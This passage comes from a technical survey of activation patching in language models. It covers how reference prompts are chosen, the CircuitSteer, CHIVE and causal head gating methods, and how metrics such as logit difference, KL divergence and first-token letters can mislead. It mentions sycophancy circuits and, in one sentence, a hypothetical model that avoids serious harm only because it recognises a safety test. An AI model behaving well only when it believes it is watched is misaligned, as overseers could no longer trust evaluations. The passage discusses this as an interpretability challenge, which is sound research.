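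Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing information, and they found three signs of this. One involves a first-layer head that helps to signal that a name is a repeat. Under noise, the head largely stopped attending to the first "John" as it usually does, and patching made it look harmful to the task. This head reads the noisy embeddings directly because it is in the first layer.

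The name movers also behaved abnormally in the noise runs, where they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. On intact prompts, they gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. The replacement runs kept this pattern, with the two names' roles swapped.

The clearest evidence comes from restoring the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name movers attend. Under token replacement, restoring them fully recovered the logit difference, with a normalised effect of 1.04. Under noise, the effect was only 0.49, and the name movers did not return to their usual attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda think other corrupted information was still reaching the name movers.

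They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the peaks found with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. The results may also differ partly because the two methods test for different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum keeps the information that the subject is a famous European landmark, while strong noise can remove that too. Restoring an activation after noise may therefore recover more than the landmark's identity, and a higher peak would then correctly measure the recovery of this broader information.

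Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement over noise unless the tokens cannot be aligned or no similar word exists. Their result also affects how to read the studies by Saynova and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, which both used noise. Comparisons within those studies, such as recalled facts against guesses, are safer to rely on than the absolute height of any peak because the same corruption was applied throughout, though noise might still disrupt one kind of item more than another.

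### Tests that vary only the contrast

Zhang and Nanda worked with models from 2019 to 2021. Two studies from 2026 changed only what they compared the selected inputs with, and got rather different results.

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, look for parts of a model that they can use to steer its behaviour. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a short list of active features, many of which people can interpret. They link two features in successive layers if both are active on the same input and their directions are similar. Each link then receives a score:

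score = share of target prompts with the link − share of contrast prompts with the link

Links with high scores form the circuit. Subtracting the average direction of the circuit's features from the residual stream should reduce the behaviour. This method differs from patching because it compares two sets of prompts, not matched pairs. But taking the difference between the sets serves a similar purpose, since anything common to both cancels out.

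Saadatinia and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on two behaviours, sycophancy and toxic continuation of web text. They measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions from a user who has stated an opinion. In the table, the effect is the drop in the average probability of the sycophantic answer or in the average toxicity score. Overlap is the number of links shared with the original circuit, divided by the number of links in either circuit.

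| Contrast prompts | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: effect | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1.00 | 0.070 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| New draw from the same domain | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.82 | 0.191 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.36 | 0.170 |
| General web text | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.07 | 0.118 |
| Random re-split of target and contrast prompts | 0.22 | 0.073 | 0.43 | 0.175 |

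Discovery failed completely for sycophancy when the contrast was unrelated text. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the question format. Wikipedia articles have no lettered options, so every link involved in reading a multiple-choice question also scores highly, and the score no longer distinguishes the links specific to sycophancy. This violates the first requirement across the whole dataset. Discovery for toxicity suffered much less, perhaps because toxic prompts are themselves web text and differ from ordinary text mainly in content.

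Format cannot be the whole explanation, because a new draw of contrast prompts from the same domain cut the sycophancy effect to 0.014, below the 0.02 threshold that Saadatinia and colleagues use to distinguish an effect from noise. The random re-split changed most of the links but kept the effect. These results, from one small model, suggest that sycophancy circuits found this way are fragile even when the format matches.

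The protein study found much more stability. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, examined models that predict a hidden amino acid in a protein, much as a language model predicts a missing word. Their sequences contained the same segment twice, either exactly or with small mutations. The model could fill a gap in one copy by looking at the other, and the researchers made a reference sequence by damaging that other copy. They traced the model ESM-3 with four kinds of damage:

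- replacing every amino acid with the one that evolution most readily puts in its place
- replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones
- shuffling the segment
- hiding the segment behind mask tokens

To check that damaging the repeat did more than disturb the sequence, Pomerants and colleagues also damaged another stretch at the same distance from the gap. This lowered accuracy far less. They kept only sequences where damaging the repeat changed the model's prediction, in line with the fifth requirement. They then ranked components with a form of attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, and looked for the smallest circuit that preserved 85% of performance.

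The kind of damage affected the size of the circuit more than its content. Evolutionarily similar replacements gave the smallest circuits, and the larger circuits from the other methods contained most of the same components. Circuits found with one kind of damage also performed comparably well when Pomerants and colleagues tested them with another. Shuffling recovered 83% of the individual neurons found with similar replacements, but 73.5% of those that respond to biological categories, so using similar replacements may have slightly favoured such neurons.

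The two studies are compatible. All four kinds of damage to the protein removed a usable second copy and left the rest of the sequence intact, whereas Wikipedia text and a neutral multiple-choice question differ from a sycophantic prompt in different ways. It therefore makes sense to try several reference prompts that change the same property. If their traces agree, that is evidence that the result does not depend on the wording. Reference prompts that change different properties, as the three edits of the John and Mary sentence do, can be expected to produce different traces.

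### Finding an edit when no template exists

Templates suit behaviours that a researcher already understands well enough to write down. Many failures in ordinary use come with no hint of which part of the prompt caused them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, developed CHIVE, an automated pipeline that searches for the cause by editing the prompt. It works in four steps:

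1. Run the target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real user conversations, and sample 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second language model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Let an agent test 5 to 15 edits of the prompt. For each one, it samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have an independent judge, also a language model, score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

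In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the result lies between 2 and 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. It made similar mistakes in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, only 1 of 30 responses had the error. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The model apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

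The renamed script is nearly a finished reference prompt. It is natural code that performs the same calculation, and it has a large, measured effect on the behaviour. To trace the error, a researcher would still have to find the token at which the right and wrong ranges diverge, choose a rival, and check that the new names have as many tokens as the old ones. CHIVE does none of this because it explains behaviour rather than the model's internal computation.

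Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. They discard the cases in between. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the pipeline on Qwen3.6-27B with only ten responses per prompt and cut-offs of 50 and 10 points. If the true rates are near one half, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 13 points with 30 responses each, and about 22 points with ten. A measured change of 50 points is fairly convincing with either number of responses, but with ten, an edit that shifts the true rate by 30 points could easily appear to do almost nothing.

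An edit that causes a large change in behaviour may still be uninformative. For their evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason. For example, small changes in wording can turn a story's heroine from Sarah into Anna, but tracing such an edit would probably reveal little about how the model chooses names. Edits that the agent considered promising but that had no effect are also useful, as controls for the edit that worked.

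For some behaviours, even a thorough search may not find a clean edit. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* gives the example of a model that refrains from serious harm because it has recognised a safety test. The ideal reference prompt would present the same opportunity in a setting that the model takes to be real. Such a prompt is very hard to write because realistic scenarios rarely offer a model the chance to do serious harm.

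### Doing without a reference prompt

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) object that matched pairs limit the method to tasks that fit a template. They cite the MATH dataset, which includes one problem about an infinite series of cosines and another about the complex solutions of a quadratic equation. No common template covers both, and models usually solve such problems over many steps of written reasoning. On this view, researchers know most about how models handle the John and Mary sentence because it is easy to edit, and much less about the abilities that people use models for.

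Their alternative needs only a dataset of prompts with the desired answers, which can be long. Each attention head receives a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. The model itself stays fixed while an optimiser adjusts all the gates together to make the desired answers as probable as possible. A gate near 1 is ambiguous at this stage, because the head may be essential or may simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore continue from the same starting point twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0:

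| Gate under pressure towards 1 | Gate under pressure towards 0 | Role of the head |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | facilitating: the task needs it |
| low | low | interfering: the task goes better without it |
| high | low | irrelevant: the gate follows the pressure |

Nam and colleagues ran the method on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. About 53% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on mathematics, compared with 26% on syntax and 27% on common-sense questions. The probability of the right answer fell when they switched off heads with high facilitation scores and rose when they switched off interfering heads. Heads that earlier patching studies had identified received clearly higher facilitation scores than other heads on the same tasks.

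Gating can find heads that do the same essential work on both prompts of a pair, because closing the gate of such a head damages the answer. Patching would miss these heads. However, gating is much less precise than patching with a pair. Each head has one gate for the whole text, so the result does not show at which token the head matters, and MLP layers have no gates. Turning a head down also gives later layers inputs they would not normally receive, which is the same concern Zhang and Nanda raise about noise.

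The results also vary between runs. On the syntax task, at most 1.5% of heads were facilitating in all ten runs, while 68% to 73%, depending on the model, were facilitating in at least one. Nam and colleagues conclude that many different sets of heads can perform the task and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation may instead come from the optimisation, but either way a single run is weak evidence about a particular head.

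Without a reference prompt, the greatest loss is the ability to ask which heads perform a particular step. Nam and colleagues give the example of a prompt with ten pairs of opposites followed by a new word. The model has to infer from the pairs that the task is to find opposites, and then find the opposite of the new word. The gates mark the heads for both steps as facilitating, so they cannot separate the two groups.

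To distinguish between learning from examples and following instructions, Nam and colleagues wrote a second version of each task that replaced most of the examples with an instruction, such as to give the word with the opposite meaning. They then fitted one set of gates to preserve performance on one version while destroying it on the other, using five word tasks for fitting and a sixth for testing. When the test task was singular and plural, gates fitted to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. Gates fitted to preserve instruction following separated the two much less well. They lowered accuracy with examples to 0%, but also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

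Nam and colleagues' method contrasts two versions of a task, so the prompts don't need to align token by token, which makes the method easier to apply to varied material. The researcher must still decide what should differ and what should stay the same. Nam and colleagues recommend the method for exploration, alongside patching. For a benchmark with no template, gating could first narrow down the heads that matter, and matched pairs written for a few suitable items could then test what those heads respond to.

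## Choosing a metric for a one-token answer

Once researchers have their two prompts, they have to decide which number to compute from the output. Most examples so far have used the logit difference, but published traces also use accuracy, probability and several other scores. The same attention head can look important under one metric and irrelevant under another.

### Seven scores for the same output

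Let a be the answer token, b the rival, z the logits and p the probabilities. Sums run over the whole vocabulary, and logarithms are natural. The last column gives each metric's value in the first TransformerLens example, where GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

| Metric | Formula | Value for "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if z(a) is the highest logit, otherwise 0 | 1 |
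| Rank | number of tokens with a higher logit than a | 0 |
| Probability | p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(j)) | 0.70 |
| Log-probability | log p(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(j)) | −0.36 |
| Logit | z(a) | 18.09 |
| Logit difference | z(a) − z(b) | 2.74 |
| KL divergence | Σ p_selected(i) × log(p_selected(i) / p(i)) | 0 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a run's whole output distribution is from the distribution on the selected prompt. It is 0 here because this is the selected run. A patch into the reference run has a positive effect if it lowers the divergence.

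The logit difference equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, because the term log Σ exp(z(j)) is the same for both and cancels. A single logit depends on an arbitrary baseline shared by all logits, so researchers should subtract the mean logit before using one as a metric. TransformerLens does this by default.

| Metric | Responds to | Misses | Saturates |
|---|---|---|---|
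| Accuracy | the answer gaining or losing first place | every change that leaves first place as it was | everywhere except at that threshold |
| Rank | the answer overtaking other tokens, or falling behind them | changes in the margin that alter no order | once the answer is in first place |
| Probability | changes while the answer is a serious contender | components that lower an answer already near 0 | near 0 and near 1 |
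| Log-probability | relative changes in the answer's probability, even tiny ones | whether the answer rose or its competitors fell | near a probability of 1 |
| Logit | anything added to the answer's score | changes in competing tokens | does not saturate |
| Logit difference | the preference for the answer over the rival | anything that moves both tokens equally | does not saturate |
| KL divergence | any change in the output distribution | whether the change concerns the behaviour under study | when both runs are confident of the same token |

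### The same contribution at different starting points

Suppose that a component adds 2 to the answer's logit and leaves all others alone. How much the probability changes depends on the answer's log-odds, which compare its probability with that of everything else:

log-odds of a = log(p(a) / (1 − p(a))) = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all tokens except a

The component raises the log-odds by exactly 2, whatever their starting value. The other metrics can change by very different amounts:

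| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability | Gain in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6 points | 1.94 | 2 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 points | 1.00 | 2 |
| 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 0.01 | 2 |

The component looks about 50 times as important in the middle row as in the last when its effect is measured by probability. Items whose probability starts near the middle of the range therefore dominate an average of probability effects over a dataset. Log-probability works well when the answer's probability starts low, but it stops rising once the answer is nearly certain, even though the answer's logit can keep rising relative to the alternatives.

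The logit difference suits transformers because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of the sum, apart from a normalisation step before the output. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains, a component can therefore easily contribute a fixed amount to the logit difference, but how much this changes the answer's probability depends on what the other components contribute.

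KL divergence also saturates. *Learning to Infer* (2026), a work on statistical inference, gives a bound for changes that move no logit by more than c. The divergence from the original distribution is then at most exp(2c) × (1 − the original's highest probability). For c = 1 and a highest probability of 99.9%, the limit is 0.0074, while the logit difference could still change by 2.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models respond to a conversation partner's expertise, gives an extreme example. Patching between the prompts in each of 48 pairs produced KL divergences of only about 10⁻⁸. Yet the patched and unpatched runs shared 97% of their five most probable tokens when the first layers were patched, and only about 67% at layer 32. A divergence of 10⁻⁸ implies that no token's probability changed by more than about 0.01 percentage points, so the reordering must have involved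 tokens that were very improbable or almost tied. The overlap measure was sensitive to a shift that would almost never change the text the model writes.

### When accuracy cannot move

Accuracy does not reflect a component's effect when every answer stays right or every answer stays wrong. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit continuation above 32 is valid. The model's top choice was valid in 100% of cases. A patch could move a lot of probability from valid to invalid years without changing that figure, as long as a valid year remained the most likely answer.

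In denoising, accuracy usually starts at 0 because the model gives the wrong answer on the reference prompt. Suppose m, the logit difference, is −3.2 on the reference prompt and 3.2 on the other, and three heads each raise it by 2.2. Patching any one of them into the reference run brings m to −1.0, so accuracy stays at 0 and none of the heads seems to matter. If the researcher patches them cumulatively, accuracy jumps when the second head takes m from −1.0 to 1.2. The second head then appears responsible for the whole effect, although all three contribute equally.

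For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends continuous metrics for exploring a mechanism. Accuracy is more useful for confirming a mechanism, when you want to check whether a complete set of components gets the answers right.

### One experiment under two metrics

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the metric matters by scoring the same patches in different ways. They extended their factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL from the last subject token to every token position. They then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

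| Reference prompt | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced by a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly has the largest effect when measured by probability, as Meng and colleagues claimed using that metric. When measured by logit difference, its effect is only slightly the largest with replaced subjects, and is smaller than that of the middle tokens with noise.

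Probability is nonlinear in log-odds, which may explain much of this gap. If the probability starts at 1%, adding 2 to the log-odds raises it by about 6 percentage points, while adding 4 raises it by about 35. A twofold difference between two sites in log-odds can thus become a nearly sixfold difference in probability. The larger ratio may therefore exaggerate how concentrated the computation is, though both metrics indicate that the last subject token contributes.

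When Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name and measured probability, they also missed one of the two negative name mover heads, which work against the right answer. They found both heads with either logit difference or KL divergence.

The right name's average probability in the reference run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda's threshold of two standard deviations required a drop of at least 0.027, to about 0.003. The head's measured effect was −0.022, which fell short. With noise instead of a swapped name, the average probability was 0.13, which left more room for a drop, and the probability metric detected both heads.

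Zhang and Nanda confirmed this explanation by replacing all three names with unrelated ones. The right name's probability then fell to 0.0005 in the reference run, and probability detected neither harmful head, while logit difference still detected both. A trace that uses probability can therefore miss components that work against the answer, and is more likely to miss them the more the reference prompt suppresses the answer.

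### False recovery under the logit difference

A weakness of the logit difference is that it can count damage to the model as partial restoration of the behaviour. Suppose that m is 4 on the selected prompt and −4 on the reference prompt. If a patch damages the model so badly that every token becomes equally likely, m becomes 0 and the normalised effect is (0 + 4) / 8 = 0.5, even though the patch has restored none of the behaviour.

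Nanda warns about this for symmetric pairs such as the John and Mary sentences. Checking the two logits separately shows how each one changed. The figures below are invented and assume GPT-2's vocabulary size of 50,257 tokens, with a logit of 0 for every token except the two names.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | m | Normalised effect | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
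| Selected prompt | 16 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 98% |
| Reference prompt | 12 | 16 | −4 | 0 | 2% |
| Patch that moves both names halfway | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0.5 | 49% |
| Patch that only lowers "John" | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Patch that flattens the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.002% |

All three patches have the same normalised effect. Probability distinguishes the patch that flattens the output but hardly separates the other two, because "Mary" becomes more probable when the logit for "John" falls, even if the logit for "Mary" stays the same. Distinguishing all three requires measuring the two logits separately.

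A patch that only lowers the score for "John" may have copied in a signal that suppresses the name, or it may have disabled a component that was promoting it. To find out which, a researcher can repeat the patch with an activation from an unrelated prompt. If the score falls just as far, the effect does not depend on anything specific to the original source prompt.

Another safeguard is to compare the answer with a token that neither prompt favours. For the landmark prompts, Nanda suggests the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin". This difference is high for the Eiffel Tower and should be close to 0 for the Colosseum, so a patch that only flattens the output barely raises it. Subtracting also cancels any general boost to city names. However, the difference does not measure whether the patch has weakened "Rome", so it works best alongside the usual metric.

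A fixed bias towards one token over another is easier to remove. Nanda found that one constant term in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", compared with a typical logit difference of about 3. Such a constant cancels in the normalised effect because it shifts m equally in every run, but it can still distort raw logit differences and accuracy. Averaging the logit difference over each prompt and a copy with the names swapped removes the constant from that average.

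### Several rivals or several right answers

In a multiple-choice question with four options, a component may help by lowering the logits of the three wrong options. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) therefore measures how the right option's logit changes relative to the mean of all four. For example, if a patch lowers each wrong option's logit by 1 and leaves the right option's unchanged, the mean falls by 0.75, so the measure rises by 0.75. The study also records whether the right option's logit becomes the highest of the four.

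The greater-than task has many right answers. Writing Y for the last two digits of the start year, Hanna and colleagues used two metrics:

- probability difference = total probability of years above Y − total probability of years up to and including Y
- cutoff sharpness = probability of Y + 1 − probability of Y − 1

The probability difference measures how much more probability the model gives to valid years than to invalid ones. But a model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score without using the start year. Cutoff sharpness detects this failure because it would be 0 for almost every start year. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. The sharpness is low partly because the model spreads its probability over many valid years.

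The two metrics can also move in opposite directions. Hanna and colleagues ran the components they had identified on the original sentences and the rest of the model on versions whose start year ended in 01. The probability difference fell to 72.7%, but the cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. A researcher who recorded only the sharpness might have concluded that the isolated components did the task better than the full model.

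The answer set must contain only tokens that the model could naturally produce at that position. GPT-2's tokenizer normally splits "1732" into "17" and "32" but keeps "1700" as one token, so the model is unlikely to predict "00" after "17", even where 1700 would be a sensible year. Hanna and colleagues excluded start years that the tokenizer keeps as one token, along with the lowest and highest years in each century that it splits normally, so that every sentence had at least one valid and one invalid answer with normal tokenization.

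Subject-verb agreement also requires comparing sets of verbs, because "The keys on the cabinet" can continue with "are", "have" or many other plural verbs. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the total for verbs that disagree. They used the same kind of metric for naming categories, where both "gems" and "gemstones" are correct after "diamonds, and other".

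The difference between two sets' total probabilities depends on how likely the next token is to come from either set, as well as on how that probability is split between them. Suppose that plural verbs have a total probability of 0.28 and singular verbs 0.02. A patch that doubles both makes a verb more likely without affecting agreement, since plural verbs are still 14 times as likely as singular ones, but the difference rises from 0.26 to 0.52.

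Some researchers use logits instead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a metric that adds up the logits of all singular verbs and subtracts those of all plural verbs. This difference is unreliable when the sets differ in size. With a start year of 1732, there are 67 valid endings and 33 invalid ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the metric by 34 without changing the output probabilities. Using the mean of each set fixes this, but very unlikely tokens still count as much as likely ones.

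The log of the ratio between the two total probabilities avoids these problems:

log-odds between sets = log Σ exp(z(i)) over right answers − log Σ exp(z(j)) over wrong answers

In the verb example, the formula gives log 14, or 2.64, both before and after the patch. Likely tokens count for more, and adding a constant to every logit has no effect. With one token in each set, the formula is the ordinary logit difference. It can also give the same false recovery, so the totals for the two sets should be recorded separately.

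### When to compare whole distributions

KL divergence can be computed without choosing an answer and a rival to compare it with, so it works for any behaviour that shows up in the next token. According to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, this is why Conmy and colleagues, who developed an automated method for finding circuits, recommended it. It suits questions about the whole output, such as whether a smaller set of components reproduces the full model's next-token distribution.

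KL divergence is also a fairer measure than logit difference when some components work against the answer. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may have a higher logit difference than the full model, and so could look better than a more accurate reconstruction. KL divergence penalizes departures from the full model's output in either direction, including overshooting.

The drawback is that it also measures changes that have nothing to do with the behaviour. In this invented example, the selected run continues the John and Mary sentence with "Mary", "John" or some other token, and two patches disturb it:

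| Run | "Mary" | "John" | All other tokens | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected prompt | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.64 | 0 |
| Patch that makes a name less likely | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 2.64 | 0.050 |
| Patch that weakens the choice of "Mary" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.053 |

The two divergences are almost equal, although only one patch affects the choice between the names. In a real model, the extra divergence could come from a change in punctuation, in style or in the preference for "the". Matched prompts reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because a patch may also disturb computations that were the same in both runs.

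*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how adding a vector to a model's activations changes whether it refuses requests, points out another problem. Plain KL divergence measures the distance from one distribution, so a patch can get a large score by moving the output away from both prompts. The study therefore also tested a directional version:

directional KL = KL(p_reference, p) − KL(p_selected, p)

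Here KL(q, p) is the divergence of a run's distribution p from q, and the result is high when p is closer to the selected prompt's distribution. Expanding the two terms shows why this metric might behave much like a logit difference:

directional KL = constant + Σ (p_selected(i) − p_reference(i)) × z(i)

Directional KL weights each token's logit by the token's probability on the selected prompt minus its probability on the reference prompt. If the selected run is certain of "Mary" and the reference run is certain of "John", the weighted sum equals the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The study found that directional KL and the logit difference performed similarly, and it kept the logit difference as its main metric. The formula implies that directional KL has the same weakness as the logit difference on symmetric pairs, where flattening the output scores 0.5 after normalisation.

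KL divergence has no upper bound, which makes scores hard to compare between tasks. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) therefore adds a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that always lies between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues sometimes got infinite KL values for Pythia-160M because the computer had rounded tiny probabilities to 0. Calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits should avoid this. The gradient of the KL divergence is also zero at the unpatched selected run, which affects methods that estimate patching effects from gradients.

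### Choosing a metric and checking it against others

A researcher can settle most of these questions before running the full trace:

1. State the contrast in words, such as "Mary" instead of "John" or a plural verb instead of a singular one. With one answer and one rival, use the logit difference. With several right or wrong answers, use the log-odds between the sets. If the question concerns the whole output, use KL divergence.
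2. Run both prompts without patching, and record the answer's probability and the accuracy. If the probability is close to 0 or 1, do not rely on it to rank components.
3. Choose the main metric now, so that the appearance of the trace cannot influence the choice.
4. In every patched run, save the logits of the answer, the rival and a control token, along with the metrics. The model run accounts for nearly all the cost, so extra metrics are cheap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests a table with one row per patch and one column per metric.
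5. Look for components whose importance depends on the metric, and find out why before interpreting them.

The pattern of disagreement often points to the cause:

| Disagreement | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The logit difference rises, but the answer's logit does not | the patch only lowered the rival | patch in an activation from an unrelated prompt |
| The logit difference changes, but the probability hardly does | the probability is near 0 or 1, or other tokens dominate | look at the log-probability and the top tokens |
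| The probability rises, but the logit difference does not | the patch raised the answer and the rival together | add up the probability of all tokens of that type |
| The KL divergence changes, but the logit difference does not | the patch affected other tokens | list the tokens that contribute most to the divergence |
| Accuracy jumps at one component, but several change the logit difference | one component happened to cross the threshold | plot m as the components are patched in turn |

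A metric can also come from inside the model. For example, measuring a name mover head's attention to "Mary" can help identify the components that control that head. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, used similarity to an internal vector as its main measure and compared it with KL divergence. The two measures identified almost exactly the same heads and neurons. This agreement is reassuring because one measure uses an intermediate activation and the other uses the final output. Agreement between probability and log-probability would be weaker evidence, since both are calculated from the same number.

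## Scoring behaviour that no single token expresses

The logit difference can measure the wrong thing even though it does not saturate. To use it to study whether a model flatters its user, refuses a request or writes in verse, a researcher has to assume that two tokens at one position stand for the behaviour. The logit difference is then a proxy, an easily measured quantity used in place of the behaviour itself. A trace made with a poor proxy can look as clear as any other, because the components it highlights do change the logit difference.

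### The first token of an answer

Suppose that the right answer is "New York" and the rival is "New Orleans". Both start with the token "New", so their logit difference at that position is 0 in every run. With "Boston" as the rival the number moves, but it also rises when a patch makes "New Orleans" more likely. The remedy is to add "New" to both prompts and compare "York" with "Orleans" at the next position. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the shared token cancels from the comparison anyway:

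log P("New York") − log P("New Orleans") = log P("York" after "New") − log P("Orleans" after "New")

A chat model's first token may have almost no effect on whether its answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start their solutions to mathematics problems with different tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. Yet it solved nearly the same share of problems whichever token it started with. In the base version, which was not trained to follow instructions, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most likely token to 55.3% with the twentieth. A patch that shifts the chat model's first token therefore probably reveals more about how the model opens a reply than about how it does mathematics.

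### Letters that disagree with the written answer

Multiple choice fixes the position to measure, but the letter with the highest logit there is not always the option the model chooses when it writes a full reply. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways this happens. The model may be likely to begin with another word, as in "I believe the answer is A", so the ranking of the letters at the first position is weak evidence of its answer. The first token may also match an option letter by accident, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

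Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the mismatch on six chat models. They took the letter with the highest first-token probability, let the model write its reply, and used a trained classifier to read the chosen option from the text. These are the results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects:

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
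|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Two ways of scoring answers can give similar accuracies but disagree on many questions. Mistral 7B v0.1 had almost the same accuracy whether scored by its answer letter or its text answer, but the two differed on about one question in seven. This matters for tracing, which works on individual items.

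On 414 questions about public issues, the rate of mismatch between the first-token choice and the written answer ranged from 66.2% for Llama 2 7B to 13.3% for the 70B model. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, since first-token scoring still picks an option when the model declines to answer. The prompt also mattered. When it included a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

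These figures are for models from 2023 and were already much lower for the larger ones. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the researchers altered the prompt. The exception was Mistral, whose first-token and written answers matched and were about equally stable.

Cappelletti and colleagues address this by starting the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and measuring the letters that follow. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, this raised first-token accuracy in all eight models, by between 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). In a patching experiment, both prompts of a pair should end with the same prefix.

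A forced prefix makes the model answer at once, so tracing that answer may identify components that the model doesn't need when it can reason first. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of abstract reasoning in models that process images and text, set the output of three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero after finding them by tracing the direct answer. Accuracy fell to chance when the model answered directly, but was 100% when it reasoned in writing first.

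An intervention can also change which letter a model favours without changing the judgement behind it. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) by adding steering vectors to the model's activations. They built the vectors from questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With the original letters, the vectors raised the target label's score relative to the other label's by 4.63 on average. Under the five new assignments, the shift towards the target's original letter was still 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the target label itself ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A second dataset gave a similar result overall, but on a third the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

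A researcher can run the same check with patching by copying an activation from a prompt where the right answer is labelled A into one where the same answer is labelled C. If A becomes more likely, the activation carries the letter, and if C becomes more likely, it carries the content of the answer.

### One answer in many wordings

A free-text answer can be worded in many ways, and the wordings share the available probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not on the list. A wrong option such as "puddle" can then score higher than the right one, even if the model puts most of its probability on some kind of bath.

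Small differences in wording can change a score substantially. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as a reason why a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first about 55 times as likely. When Holtzman and colleagues reversed the sentence and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after each time, both scored about −12. The scored text was now the same in both cases, so the two times no longer competed for probability.

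Most questions can't be reversed like this, so they proposed dividing by how likely the answer is without the question:

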